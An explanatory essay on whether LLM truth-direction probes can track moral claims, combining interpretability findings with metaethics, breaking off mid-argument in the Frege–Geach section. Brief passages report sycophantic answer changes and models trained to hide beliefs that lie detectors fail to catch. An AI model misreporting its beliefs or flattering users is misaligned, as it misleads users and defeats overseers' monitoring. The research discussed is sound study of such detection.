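# Can a Truth Direction Represent Moral Claims, or Only Descriptive Facts?

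## Truth directions, moral claims and the question between them

A truth direction is a line in the internal activity of a large language model along which true and false statements separate. Researchers look for such directions because a model sometimes outputs a falsehood even though its internal activity carries information that could identify the statement as false. Reading that activity reliably would help people catch the falsehood. Most of this work uses plain factual statements such as "Paris is in France". But people also ask language models about right and wrong, and a direction found using facts about cities may not measure anything in "stealing is wrong". Philosophers have argued for about a century over whether such sentences can be true or false. This debate is part of metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, would make them true.

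### Hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, this list has 8,192 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that their test statements varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions in this space.

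A ten-token sentence run through forty layers produces four hundred hidden states, and researchers have to choose which to examine. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose by experiment. They gave a LLaMA-2 model a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict, TRUE or FALSE. A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto. They then copied hidden states, one at a time, from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far each copy moved the model towards TRUE. The hidden states that mattered were in three places. Those over the city's name probably encoded the city, and those at the end of the prompt already encoded the answer. The rest were over the last word of the statement and its full stop, where the model seems to gather information about the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark used this last group to fit their truth directions.

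### Fitting a direction

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property of the input from hidden states. The simplest probe for truth uses the difference of means. Average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean hidden state of the true statements, μ⁻ is the mean hidden state of the false ones, and θ is the direction. To score a new statement, we multiply each number in its hidden state by the corresponding number in θ and add the products. A higher score counts as closer to "true".

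An invented example with two numbers per hidden state shows how this works and where it goes wrong. In this example, truth adds 2 to the first number, geography adds 2 to both, and arithmetic subtracts 2 from both.

| Statement | Hidden state | Score, difference of means | Score, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (4, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four (true) | (0, −2) | 0 | 2 |
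| Denver is in Vietnam (false) | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four (false) | (−2, −2) | −4 | 0 |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (0, 0), so θ is (2, 0), which is exactly what truth adds to a hidden state in this example. But the probe scores the false claim about Denver above the true claim about eighty-one, because the topic also affects the first number.

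Logistic regression instead fits the weights to make the known labels as probable as possible, where the probability of "true" is the weighted sum mapped to a value between 0 and 1. On these four statements, the resulting direction is proportional to (1, −1). Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the effect of the topic, which cleanly separates the two classes.

The difference can be measured with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case (here, a true statement) above a random negative one. The table has four true–false pairs. Difference of means orders three of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75, and logistic regression orders all four correctly, for 1.0. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC well below that means the probe tends to score false statements above true ones. Because AUROC depends only on order, it could be 1.0 among the moral sentences in a test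 even if all of them scored lower than every factual sentence, true or false.

A probe may classify statements well using a direction that the model doesn't use. Researchers test for this by steering, which means adding the direction to the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. In the example, the worse classifier's direction is better for steering. Adding that direction, (2, 0), to the state for "Denver is in Vietnam" gives (4, 2), the state for a true claim about geography. Adding the other classifier's direction, (1, −1), gives (3, 1), which matches no state in the table.

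Marks and Tegmark found the same in real models. They scored steering on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, with directions fitted on statements about cities and tested on Spanish vocabulary, difference of means scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. But steering should be treated with caution as evidence, because a direction fitted on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely final words scored 0.70. That direction classified truth poorly, and on some datasets did worse than chance.

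The classification results count against the idea that truth directions merely track how probable a text is, but the directions could still track some other property that tends to accompany truth. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they note that they therefore cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". This limitation hardly matters for facts about cities, but it may be the whole issue for moral claims, since a moral claim can be widely accepted while philosophers dispute whether it is true, or could be.

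One account of how truth directions form strengthens the worry. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones, because the truth or falsity of earlier statements helps predict what comes next. This mechanism does not seem to require that the statements be factual. If writers who accept one familiar moral verdict tend to accept the others, moral sentences could separate for the same reason, although the experiment did not test this.

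Researchers also disagree about how general and reliable these directions are, even for facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that having one is closely related to a model's capability. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds statements that the model represents as neither true nor false, and finds that common linear classifiers are unreliable. Some probes also fail on statements that contain "not".

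### Descriptive claims and moral claims

"The knife is sharp" is a descriptive claim because it states how things are, not whether they are good, right or required. "The theft was wrong" is a moral claim. Two people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "square", "gold" and "wombat" as descriptive terms and "good", "bad", "ought", "right" and "wrong" as evaluative ones. Other cases are harder to classify. "This is a good knife" evaluates the knife, but not morally. "Cruel", "selfish" and "generous" both evaluate and describe, and philosophers call such concepts thick. Calling an act bad implies very little about what took place, whereas calling it selfish implies that somebody put themselves ahead of others. Philosophers dispute whether the description can be separated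 from the evaluation. John McDowell argued that an outsider who did not grasp the evaluative point of such a word could not work out which new cases it applies to. Thick concepts are a practical problem for experimenters because a probe might classify "the guard was cruel" correctly from the descriptive part alone.

"Most people think theft is wrong" is a different kind of hard case. It contains the word "wrong", but it is descriptive, and a survey could settle it. A. J. Ayer, the British philosopher known for arguing against moral truth, pointed out in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that even "x is wrong" may express a moral judgment or merely state that a particular society finds x repugnant. A hidden state over those words might encode either meaning, and a high score on a truth direction would not show which.

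Conversely, a sentence can have a moral subject without making a moral claim. Ying and colleagues include a set of "ethical" truths in their tests and give the example "I told the jury the correct information". That sentence reports an act without judging it. Its label in the dataset depends on whether people generally recognise such behaviour as ethical.

### The main positions in metaethics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) sorts the main views with two questions: do moral claims purport to report facts, and are any of them true?

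Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. G. E. Moore held it, and thought that "good" refers to a property that no definition in natural terms can capture. Moral realists are cognitivists who also think that some moral claims are true. Peter Railton is a realist who, unlike Moore, tries to find room for moral facts within the world that science describes. Error theorists agree that moral claims aim at the truth but think that none of them is true, much as an atheist thinks that no sincere claim about what God wants is true. J. L. Mackie is the best-known defender of error theory, and Fisher, in *Error theory*, quotes the slogan: "There are no objective values."

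Noncognitivists answer no to the first question, holding that moral judgments are desire-like attitudes and not ordinary beliefs. Ayer held that "Stealing money is wrong" has no factual meaning and works like "Stealing money!!" said in a tone of horror. Mark Schroeder writes in *Frege–Geach problem* (2012) that for Ayer, "wrong" is more like "dammit" than like "common".

Expressivism, in the narrower sense now usual, holds that the meaning of a moral sentence is explained by the attitude it expresses. Allan Gibbard has developed the view most systematically. He first took the basic attitude to be the acceptance of norms, and later something closer to planning. Expressing an attitude is different from reporting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* compares booing with saying that one dislikes something. "I disapprove of stealing" reports an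 attitude, so it is a descriptive claim about the speaker and is true or false like any other.

### One question or three

To ask whether a truth direction can represent moral claims is to ask at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

One semantic question is whether moral sentences are truth-apt, meaning able to be true or false. Philosophers approach it by studying how moral language behaves, including how "wrong" works within larger sentences, which noncognitivists have well-known difficulty explaining.

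The psychological question is whether the state behind a moral verdict is more like a belief or a desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* distinguishes the two by direction of fit. A belief is meant to match the world, while the world would have to change to match a desire. For a language model, the question is whether the internal state behind its moral verdicts works like the one behind its factual answers or the one behind its choices between options. Most noncognitivists deny both that moral sentences are true or false and that the state of mind behind them is a belief, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some views deny only one of these. For example, someone might hold that "theft is wrong" states something true or false, but that people who sincerely say it are mainly disapproving of theft.

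The experimental question is whether a direction fitted on factual sentences also sorts moral ones and, if so, by what property. Answering it requires measurements on models.

Suppose that a direction fitted on city facts scores "The theft was wrong" above "The theft was right", and does as well on a hundred similar pairs. This partly answers the experimental question, because it shows that the direction can sort moral sentences. Ayer could accept the result and still hold that neither sentence can be true. People write that theft is wrong far more often than they write that it is right, so a direction that tracks common acceptance would produce the same order. Mackie could accept the result too, but would add that both sentences are false. The psychological question also stays open, since a belief that theft is wrong, a settled disapproval of theft and a general readiness to agree with familiar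 statements would all put the pair in this order. Adding "The rescue was right" and "The rescue was wrong" would show whether the direction simply responds to the word "wrong", but not whether it tracks truth or common acceptance.

A probe's failure to sort moral claims would also settle little about whether they can be true or false. Ying and colleagues set up cases in which a model changed its answer to a science or mathematics question to suit a user who claimed expertise and had already named an answer. Probes fitted on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 at picking out these sycophantic answers, barely above guessing, yet answers to science and mathematics questions can be true or false. When the researchers trained one probe on all their domains together, it did well on sycophancy too, so the model had a usable direction that the probes trained on narrower data had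 missed.

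## When a direction counts as representing belief

A direction that separates true sentences from false ones does not necessarily represent what a model believes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose four criteria for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They leave open whether language models have beliefs. They ask when an internal state is enough like a belief that calling it one helps us explain and predict the model's behavior, and treat the answer as a matter of degree.

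The usual ways of measuring belief rely on behaviour. For example, we can let a person choose between a bet that pays a dollar if one claim is true and a bet that pays a dollar if another is, and the choice shows which claim they think is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it, but researchers can inspect and change its hidden states, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for beliefs there. Bets on moral claims are awkward even between people, because someone has to settle whether, for instance, stealing is wrong before the bet can be paid.

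### Four criteria for belief

Accuracy requires the direction to give mostly right answers on subjects the model should know, such as scoring "Paris is the capital of France" above "Penguins can fly". True beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well, so if a state is often wrong and the model still performs well, something else must explain the performance. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We start by assuming the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but assume nothing about their views on monetary policy. Accuracy tests must therefore exclude claims with no settled answer, such as "humans have free will", even though people would like to know whether models believe them.

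We can check whether it is raining by looking outside, but however obvious "stealing is wrong" seems, we can check only that nearly everyone accepts it. If researchers use that acceptance to label moral claims as true, a probe that detects only acceptance will score perfectly. For factual claims, researchers can distinguish truth from acceptance by using popular misconceptions, where most people are wrong and the right answer is known. Slavery, which many societies once accepted, could serve the same purpose in a moral test, but only if the researchers first decide that those societies were mistaken about a moral truth, and Ayer and Mackie both hold that there are no moral truths.

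Herrmann and Levinstein considered a weaker standard, that a belief only has to be reasonable given the model's training text. They rejected it because reasonableness is harder to test than truth and explains less of a model's success. The standard is more attractive for moral claims, since we could ask whether a verdict has good support in the training text without deciding whether it is true. But a model that had only recorded how often people condemn theft would probably meet it.

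A direction doesn't have to be accurate on every subject, however. It could be accurate on claims about cities and numbers, and researchers could then apply it to moral claims, for which they have no answer key. Whether they should trust it there depends on the other criteria.

Coherence requires the scores of related claims to be consistent. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should score about the same as "The dog is to the left of the cup". The direction also has to work on combinations, so if it works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should work on the two joined by "and". Coherence can be checked without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the scores are incoherent if they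 rank both as very likely.

This makes coherence the easiest criterion to apply to moral claims, although "not" can go in more than one place in a moral sentence. But coherence is too weak to identify belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that being believed by most Westerners has much the same logical pattern as being true. A probe that tracked public opinion on theft would give high scores to "stealing is wrong", low scores to its denial, and coherent scores to many combinations of claims.

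Uniformity requires one method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, including the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the qualities that make someone good at a job. If true claims about cities and true claims about numbers lay at opposite ends of the same line, reading them would count as two methods. A uniform direction would let us read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers we don't have, including moral questions.

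Of the four criteria, uniformity bears most directly on whether a factual truth direction can represent moral claims. A direction that succeeds on moral sentences could still be tracking common acceptance rather than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt uniformity largely for practical reasons, and they allow that a model might track truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. A direction fitted on sentences about cities could therefore fail on moral sentences even if the model has moral beliefs.

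The use requirement is that the model relies on the state as a belief when it works out what to output. Steering can test this. If we push the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", answers that depend on umbrellas should get worse. Steering results are easier to interpret for grammar than for belief. If we change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". Changing a belief has no such fixed effect, because what a model does with a belief depends on what else is going on inside it. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs would help a model that aimed to deceive as much as one that aimed to tell the truth.

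For a moral claim, we would also have to say which use is the right one. Suppose that steering changes a model's verdict on "stealing is wrong" from TRUE to FALSE. This result would fit both a cognitivist view, on which the direction carries a belief, and a noncognitivist view, on which it carries disapproval. To tell the two views apart, we would have to check what else changes, such as the conclusions the model draws or the options it chooses.

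### Early probes and the word "not"

The criteria were developed in response to probes that failed on ordinary facts. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe, a small neural network, to classify statements as true or false from a model's hidden states. They judged it by accuracy alone, and their datasets had no negated sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". By Herrmann and Levinstein's later account, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not fix the problem.

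Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had relied on coherence instead. Their method needs no labels. It takes pairs made of a statement and its opposite and looks for a probe whose two probabilities add up to one. For each pair, the probe tries to minimise

L = [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

where p(x⁺) is the probability that the probe gives to the statement and p(x⁻) is the one it gives to the opposite. The first term penalises pairs that do not add up to one. The second penalises sitting on the fence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, although both pairs add up to one.

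Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed on rephrasings with "not". They tested LLaMA 30b, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of their paper. They blamed the objective as well as the particular probes, because truth is only one of many properties that satisfy it. If 90% of people accept "theft is wrong" and 10% accept "theft is not wrong", a probe that reported those percentages would have a loss of 0.01, the same as a probe that had found a confident moral belief.

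Marks and Tegmark responded to the criticism by building their own negated datasets, which also helped them separate truth from likelihood. In their affirmative sentences, the correlation between truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gives to the text was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish vocabulary. In the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false, because "Paris" and "France" often occur together.

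A probe that tracked likelihood would therefore classify "Paris is in France" correctly and "Paris is not in France" incorrectly. Marks and Tegmark found that fitting probes on sentences together with their negations improved performance on new datasets, mostly because the probes got better at other negated sentences. This helped in practice but did not explain how "not" changes the hidden states.

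### A model with two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an answer. They described the hidden state at the end of a statement as approximately

activation = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the mean hidden state, τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is the statement's polarity, +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The general truth direction, t_G, separates true statements from false ones regardless of polarity. The other direction, t_P, also separates them, but it reverses when the statement is negated.

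In a two-dimensional example, μ is (0, 0), t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1). For "Paris is not in Australia", τ is +1 and p is −1, so the hidden state is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). The table shows the other states, calculated the same way, and the scores that two difference-of-means probes would assign.

| Statement | τ | p | Hidden state | Score, probe fitted on affirmative sentences | Score, probe fitted on both kinds |
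|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

The probe fitted on affirmative sentences uses the direction (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2). It separates those sentences perfectly, so its training data could not reveal a problem. But it gives both negated sentences a score of 0. With the random variation found in real hidden states, the scores of true and false negated sentences would both scatter around 0, and the AUROC would be about 0.5. The probe fitted on both affirmative and negated sentences uses (2, 0), because the contributions of t_P cancel in the averages, and it classifies all four sentences correctly.

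The exact result depends on how long the two directions are. For the affirmative probe, the average score of true negated sentences minus that of false ones is

4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G is longer, the probe still works on negated sentences, though less well than on affirmative ones. If the two are equally long, its accuracy on negated sentences falls to chance. If t_P is longer, the probe scores false negated sentences above true ones. With t_P = (0, 2), for instance, the false sentence "Paris is not in France" would score 6 and the true sentence "Paris is not in Australia" would score −6.

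The product τ·p is the truth value that the sentence would have without the "not". "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τ·p is +1, just as it is for "Paris is in France". A direction that carries τ·p may therefore have little to do with truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as one feature that could behave this way, since "Paris" and "France" are closely associated with or without the "not". "Stealing" and "wrong" are also closely associated, so a probe that relies on t_P could score "stealing is wrong" highly for that reason alone, and it might score "stealing is not wrong" just as highly.

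### How layers and models differ

Marks and Tegmark had already seen signs of this in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city sentences was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and the same in still later ones. In the two-direction model, they are t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P. They are roughly opposite when t_P is much longer than t_G, at right angles when t_P and t_G are equally long, and roughly the same when t_G is much longer.

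In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured the shift from t_P to t_G layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, probes fitted on affirmative city sentences were nearly perfect on other such sentences. On negated ones, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning they almost always scored false sentences above true ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third. By the middle layers, t_G was dominant and the same kind of probe worked well on negated sentences.

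Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had studied layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a general property of truth directions. This criticism doesn't refute the equation, which can describe each layer with different lengths for t_G and t_P, but it does show that a result from a single layer can be misleading. A researcher who tried a moral probe only at layer 7 would be testing a direction that fails on "Paris is not in France".

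A model's capability also seems to matter. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Yuntai Bao and colleagues fitted probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Four kinds of probe gave similar results in the more capable models, so Bao and colleagues argue, against Levinstein and Herrmann, that the inconsistency comes from the models rather than the probing methods.

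That conclusion needs some qualification, because "success" here means any AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P evenly matched in the instruction-tuned version, and the two-direction model predicts mixed results at such a layer. Some of the apparent difference between models could therefore reflect how far each model's processing has progressed by the chosen layer.

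In small models, a truth direction fitted on affirmative facts may fail on negated ones. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted such a direction at layer 14, about halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. It had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction t_G scored 0.954 on the negated facts, so the hidden states did contain information about their truth. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. If these two directions are equally long, t_P is roughly one and a half times as long as t_G, and the equation predicts the near-total reversal on negated facts.

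Coherence also requires a direction to handle logical combinations other than negation. Bao and colleagues fitted probes on single statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes did better than chance on both kinds of pair, although they were clearly weaker with "or" on three topics. So a direction fitted on simple facts can carry over to some logical combinations of facts.

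### How far one direction stretches

Uniformity has been harder to satisfy than coherence under "not", even within facts and arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", each followed by five cities, and it reached an AUROC of 0.82. A probe fitted on a two-city version, which the model can solve without really counting, reached only 0.57 on the five-city sentences. Probes fitted on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple facts also changed the best direction, which at many layers was almost at right angles to the one for the facts alone.

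"Breaking a promise to help a stranger is wrong" may take several steps to assess, so a probe fitted on simple facts about cities could fail on it for the same reason it fails on counting. A fair test of moral sentences would therefore include factual sentences of similar length and difficulty.

Vicidomini looked at how concentrated the truth signal is. The method takes pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts one hidden state from the other, and finds the single direction that captures most of these differences. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, this direction had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for logistic regression. On a harder set of facts, of which the model could complete only 32% in a sample, the scores were 0.792 and 0.854. When Vicidomini mixed that set with questions about common misconceptions, the direction scored 0.638 and logistic regression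 0.841.

Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the model knows less or the subjects are more varied, but the evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. The gap shows that the differences between true and false sentences spread out, and that the largest of them is a poor guide to the rest. It does not show that one direction is too few, because logistic regression also scores each sentence along a single direction. Adding moral sentences to a factual dataset would make it more varied still, and the resulting direction could depend a good deal on the mix.

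Some researchers already use truth directions to read a model's beliefs about subjects other than those the directions were fitted on. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on four sets of invented documents about why people use AI chatbots. In one set most users wanted to help others, in another most wanted to exploit them, and the other two described people pursuing legitimate goals of their own and people just getting a task done. Following Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, they fitted a truth direction in the original model on sentences about cities and Spanish translations, along with the negations of both. In each copy's hidden states, claims from its own documents scored higher along this direction than rival claims, and the effect was robust to negation.

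"Most users want to exploit others" is a descriptive claim, though a morally loaded one, and the experiment suggests that a direction fitted on statements about cities and vocabulary can generalize to it. The check with "not" is evidence against the direction simply picking up familiar wording. But each copy of the model had trained on more than 12,000 documents that assumed one view of users, so the result can't distinguish a direction that tracks what the documents assert from one that tracks what the model believes.

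Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to separate what a model believes from what it says by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checking those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Two probes that read hidden states and a classifier based on output probabilities worked on models that were only told to lie, but did much worse on these. A method that read only the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the check had favoured beliefs that appear in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs". The results are a reason for caution about using accuracy as a criterion, since a probe can do well on statements that a model has no reason to misreport and badly when the model's output differs from its belief.

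### From a premise to a conclusion

Getting a model to answer TRUE instead of FALSE is a narrow test of whether it uses a truth direction, because beliefs also support other beliefs. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether positions along a truth direction do this. One prompt asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight, gives the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, and then proposes an answer. The premises support "December" and contradict "June".

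The researchers moved the hidden states of such premises in Llama2-13b towards "false" along the direction, without changing the text. They then used the same direction to score the proposed answer. The change lowered the probability of answers that the premises supported and raised the probability of answers that they contradicted. A premise's position along the direction therefore affects where a later statement falls. The effect was modest, at most about ten percentage points, so other parts of the hidden state probably account for much of the inference.

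This resembles the role of a belief more than a TRUE or FALSE label does. It also suggests an experiment with moral claims. Researchers could move "lying is wrong" along the direction and check whether the scores of moral conclusions that depend on that claim move too.

But the probes also reacted to text that should have made no difference. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or random characters. In Llama2-7b, when the probes had been fitted without premises, these replacements often shifted the answer's score about as much as the real premises had. Fitting the probes on prompts that included premises reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The researchers also compared versions of another model, OLMo-7b, with and without training to follow instructions. The trained version was more sensitive to whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect,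 which suggests that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with its own assessment. If this holds for moral claims, a user who begins by asserting that stealing is fine could change the score a probe gives a few sentences later.

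## Moral sentences inside larger sentences: the Frege–Geach problem

Testing whether a moral premise supports a moral conclusion makes sense only if moral sentences can serve as premises. People routinely use them that way, but it is hard to explain how they can be premises if they express attitudes instead of stating facts. The difficulty is clearest for emotivism, the view that moral sentences express feelings.

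Ayer was an emotivist who compared calling an act wrong to using a tone of horror. On this view, someone who calls thrift a virtue does not contradict someone who calls it a vice, just as a cheer does not contradict a boo.

Ayer still left room for a kind of moral argument. If someone disapproves of every action of a certain type, we can get them to condemn a particular action by showing that it belongs to that type. The only dispute is then about a fact, and once they accept that fact, consistency requires them to condemn the action. But emotivism doesn't explain what this consistency is. Disapproving of a type of action while feeling nothing about one example of it may be odd, but it doesn't involve two contradictory statements.

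### A premise that condemns nothing

The British philosopher Peter Geach built a general objection on this weakness. In *Assertion* (1965), he began with the German logician Gottlob Frege's point that a sentence can keep the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. Someone who says "If there are canals on Mars, then Mars is inhabited" does not assert that there are canals on Mars, but "there are canals on Mars" means the same as it would on its own.

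The objection applies to any theory on which calling an act bad is condemning it and not describing it. Geach imagines a father reasoning as follows:

1. If doing a thing is bad, then getting your little brother to do it is bad too.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

The theory fits the premise about the cat, because the father does condemn tormenting the cat. It doesn't fit the conditional premise, because there he can hardly be condemning "doing a thing", and he isn't condemning every case of getting a little brother to do something. He is only saying that if doing a thing is bad, getting a little brother to do it is bad too. So if "bad" gets its meaning from being used to condemn things, it must mean something else in the conditional.

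A defender of the theory might accept that, since many words have more than one use. But the argument would then equivocate, using one word in two senses. Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, compares this to concluding that Barclays must be next to water because it is a bank. The father's argument does not equivocate. It is valid only if "bad" has the same meaning in all four places, though he uses it to condemn in only some of them.

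Geach accepts that people condemn things by calling them bad. He argues that an act of condemning can also be the assertion of something with a content, and that anyone who denies that the premise about the cat has such a content must explain how it can be a premise. The argument therefore challenges noncognitivists but does not prove that moral sentences are true or false. Philosophers call it the Frege–Geach problem and often discuss it with an example from the British philosopher Simon Blackburn: if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

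### Searle's substitutions

The philosopher John Searle raised the same problem independently in the 1960s. He held that an account of a word's meaning must let the word keep that meaning in different kinds of sentence. An account that explains the meaning of "good" by saying that speakers use it to commend things seems to fail this test. Ring, in *Meaning and Deeds*, quotes Searle's examples. The sentence "If this is good, then we ought to buy it" changes meaning if we replace "this is good" with "I commend this", and wondering whether something is good is different from wondering whether one commends it.

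Ring replies that "I commend this" was a poor paraphrase because "This is good" draws attention to the thing rather than the speaker. That seems fair, and it matches the distinction between expressing an attitude and reporting it. Ring also uses Searle's own account of promising against him. Searle thought that "If he promises" puts forward the act of promising as a hypothesis, so perhaps "If the cake is good" does the same with the act of commending the cake. This reply is less convincing, because a cake can be good without anyone having commended it, and the speaker is supposing something about the cake's quality.

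The problem also arises in constructions other than "if". Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, points out that we can hope that something is good or wonder whether it is, and we can do the same with "green". Noncognitivists hold that moral and descriptive words have different kinds of meaning, so they have to explain why the words behave alike in all these constructions.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare suggested the general form of an answer. "This is green" and "This is not green" are true in different circumstances, but "green" means the same thing in both, and "not" accounts for the difference. In the same way, "wrong" could always contribute the same attitude, and words such as "if" and "not" could turn the attitudes behind the parts of a sentence into the attitude behind the whole. As Schroeder notes, this answers the charge of equivocation but only outlines a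 theory. Noncognitivists still have to identify the attitude behind each complex sentence and show that it supports the right inferences.

Hare also hoped to learn from commands, which can appear in some complex sentences, such as "If there's beer in the fridge, get me one." But Woods observes that a command can't come directly after "if", whereas "lying is wrong" can, so a theory of commands would not by itself explain the conditional about lying.

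### Attitudes towards attitudes

Blackburn worked out such a theory for conditionals in *Spreading the Word* (1984). According to this theory, someone who accepts "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" has an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. Blackburn described it as approval of making one disapproval follow upon the other. Schroeder (2011), in *Higher-Order Attitudes, Frege's Abyss, and the Truth in Propositions*, argues that the theory works better in terms of disapproval, since a person could approve of one combination and also of its opposite. Writing D for disapproval, the two premises then express

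D(lying)

D[D(lying) without D(getting your little brother to lie)]

Suppose Anna accepts both premises but does not disapprove of getting her little brother to lie. She then has a combination of attitudes that she herself disapproves of. Blackburn calls this a "fractured sensibility" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*). Anna can resolve it by accepting the conclusion or giving up one of the premises, which are the same options a person with inconsistent beliefs has.

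The theory answers much of the original challenge. Both premises involve disapproval of lying, but the speaker expresses it in one and only refers to it in the other. The theory also lets anyone who knows the attitudes behind two simple sentences work out the attitude behind the conditional that joins them.

Sentences that mix moral and descriptive claims are harder to handle. "If stealing is fun, it's not permitted" looks like a moral claim, but in standard logic it is equivalent to "If stealing is permitted, it's no fun", which looks like a descriptive one. Woods finds it implausible that such sentences express disapproval of combining a belief with an attitude.

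The American philosopher Mark van Roojen raised a more serious objection in 1996, that this theory confuses irrational attitudes with logical inconsistency. Schroeder explains it with a pair of arguments, which can be adapted to lying. Both start from "Lying is wrong" and conclude "Getting your little brother to lie is wrong", but each has a different premise in between:

- If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
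- It is wrong to disapprove of lying without disapproving of getting your little brother to lie.

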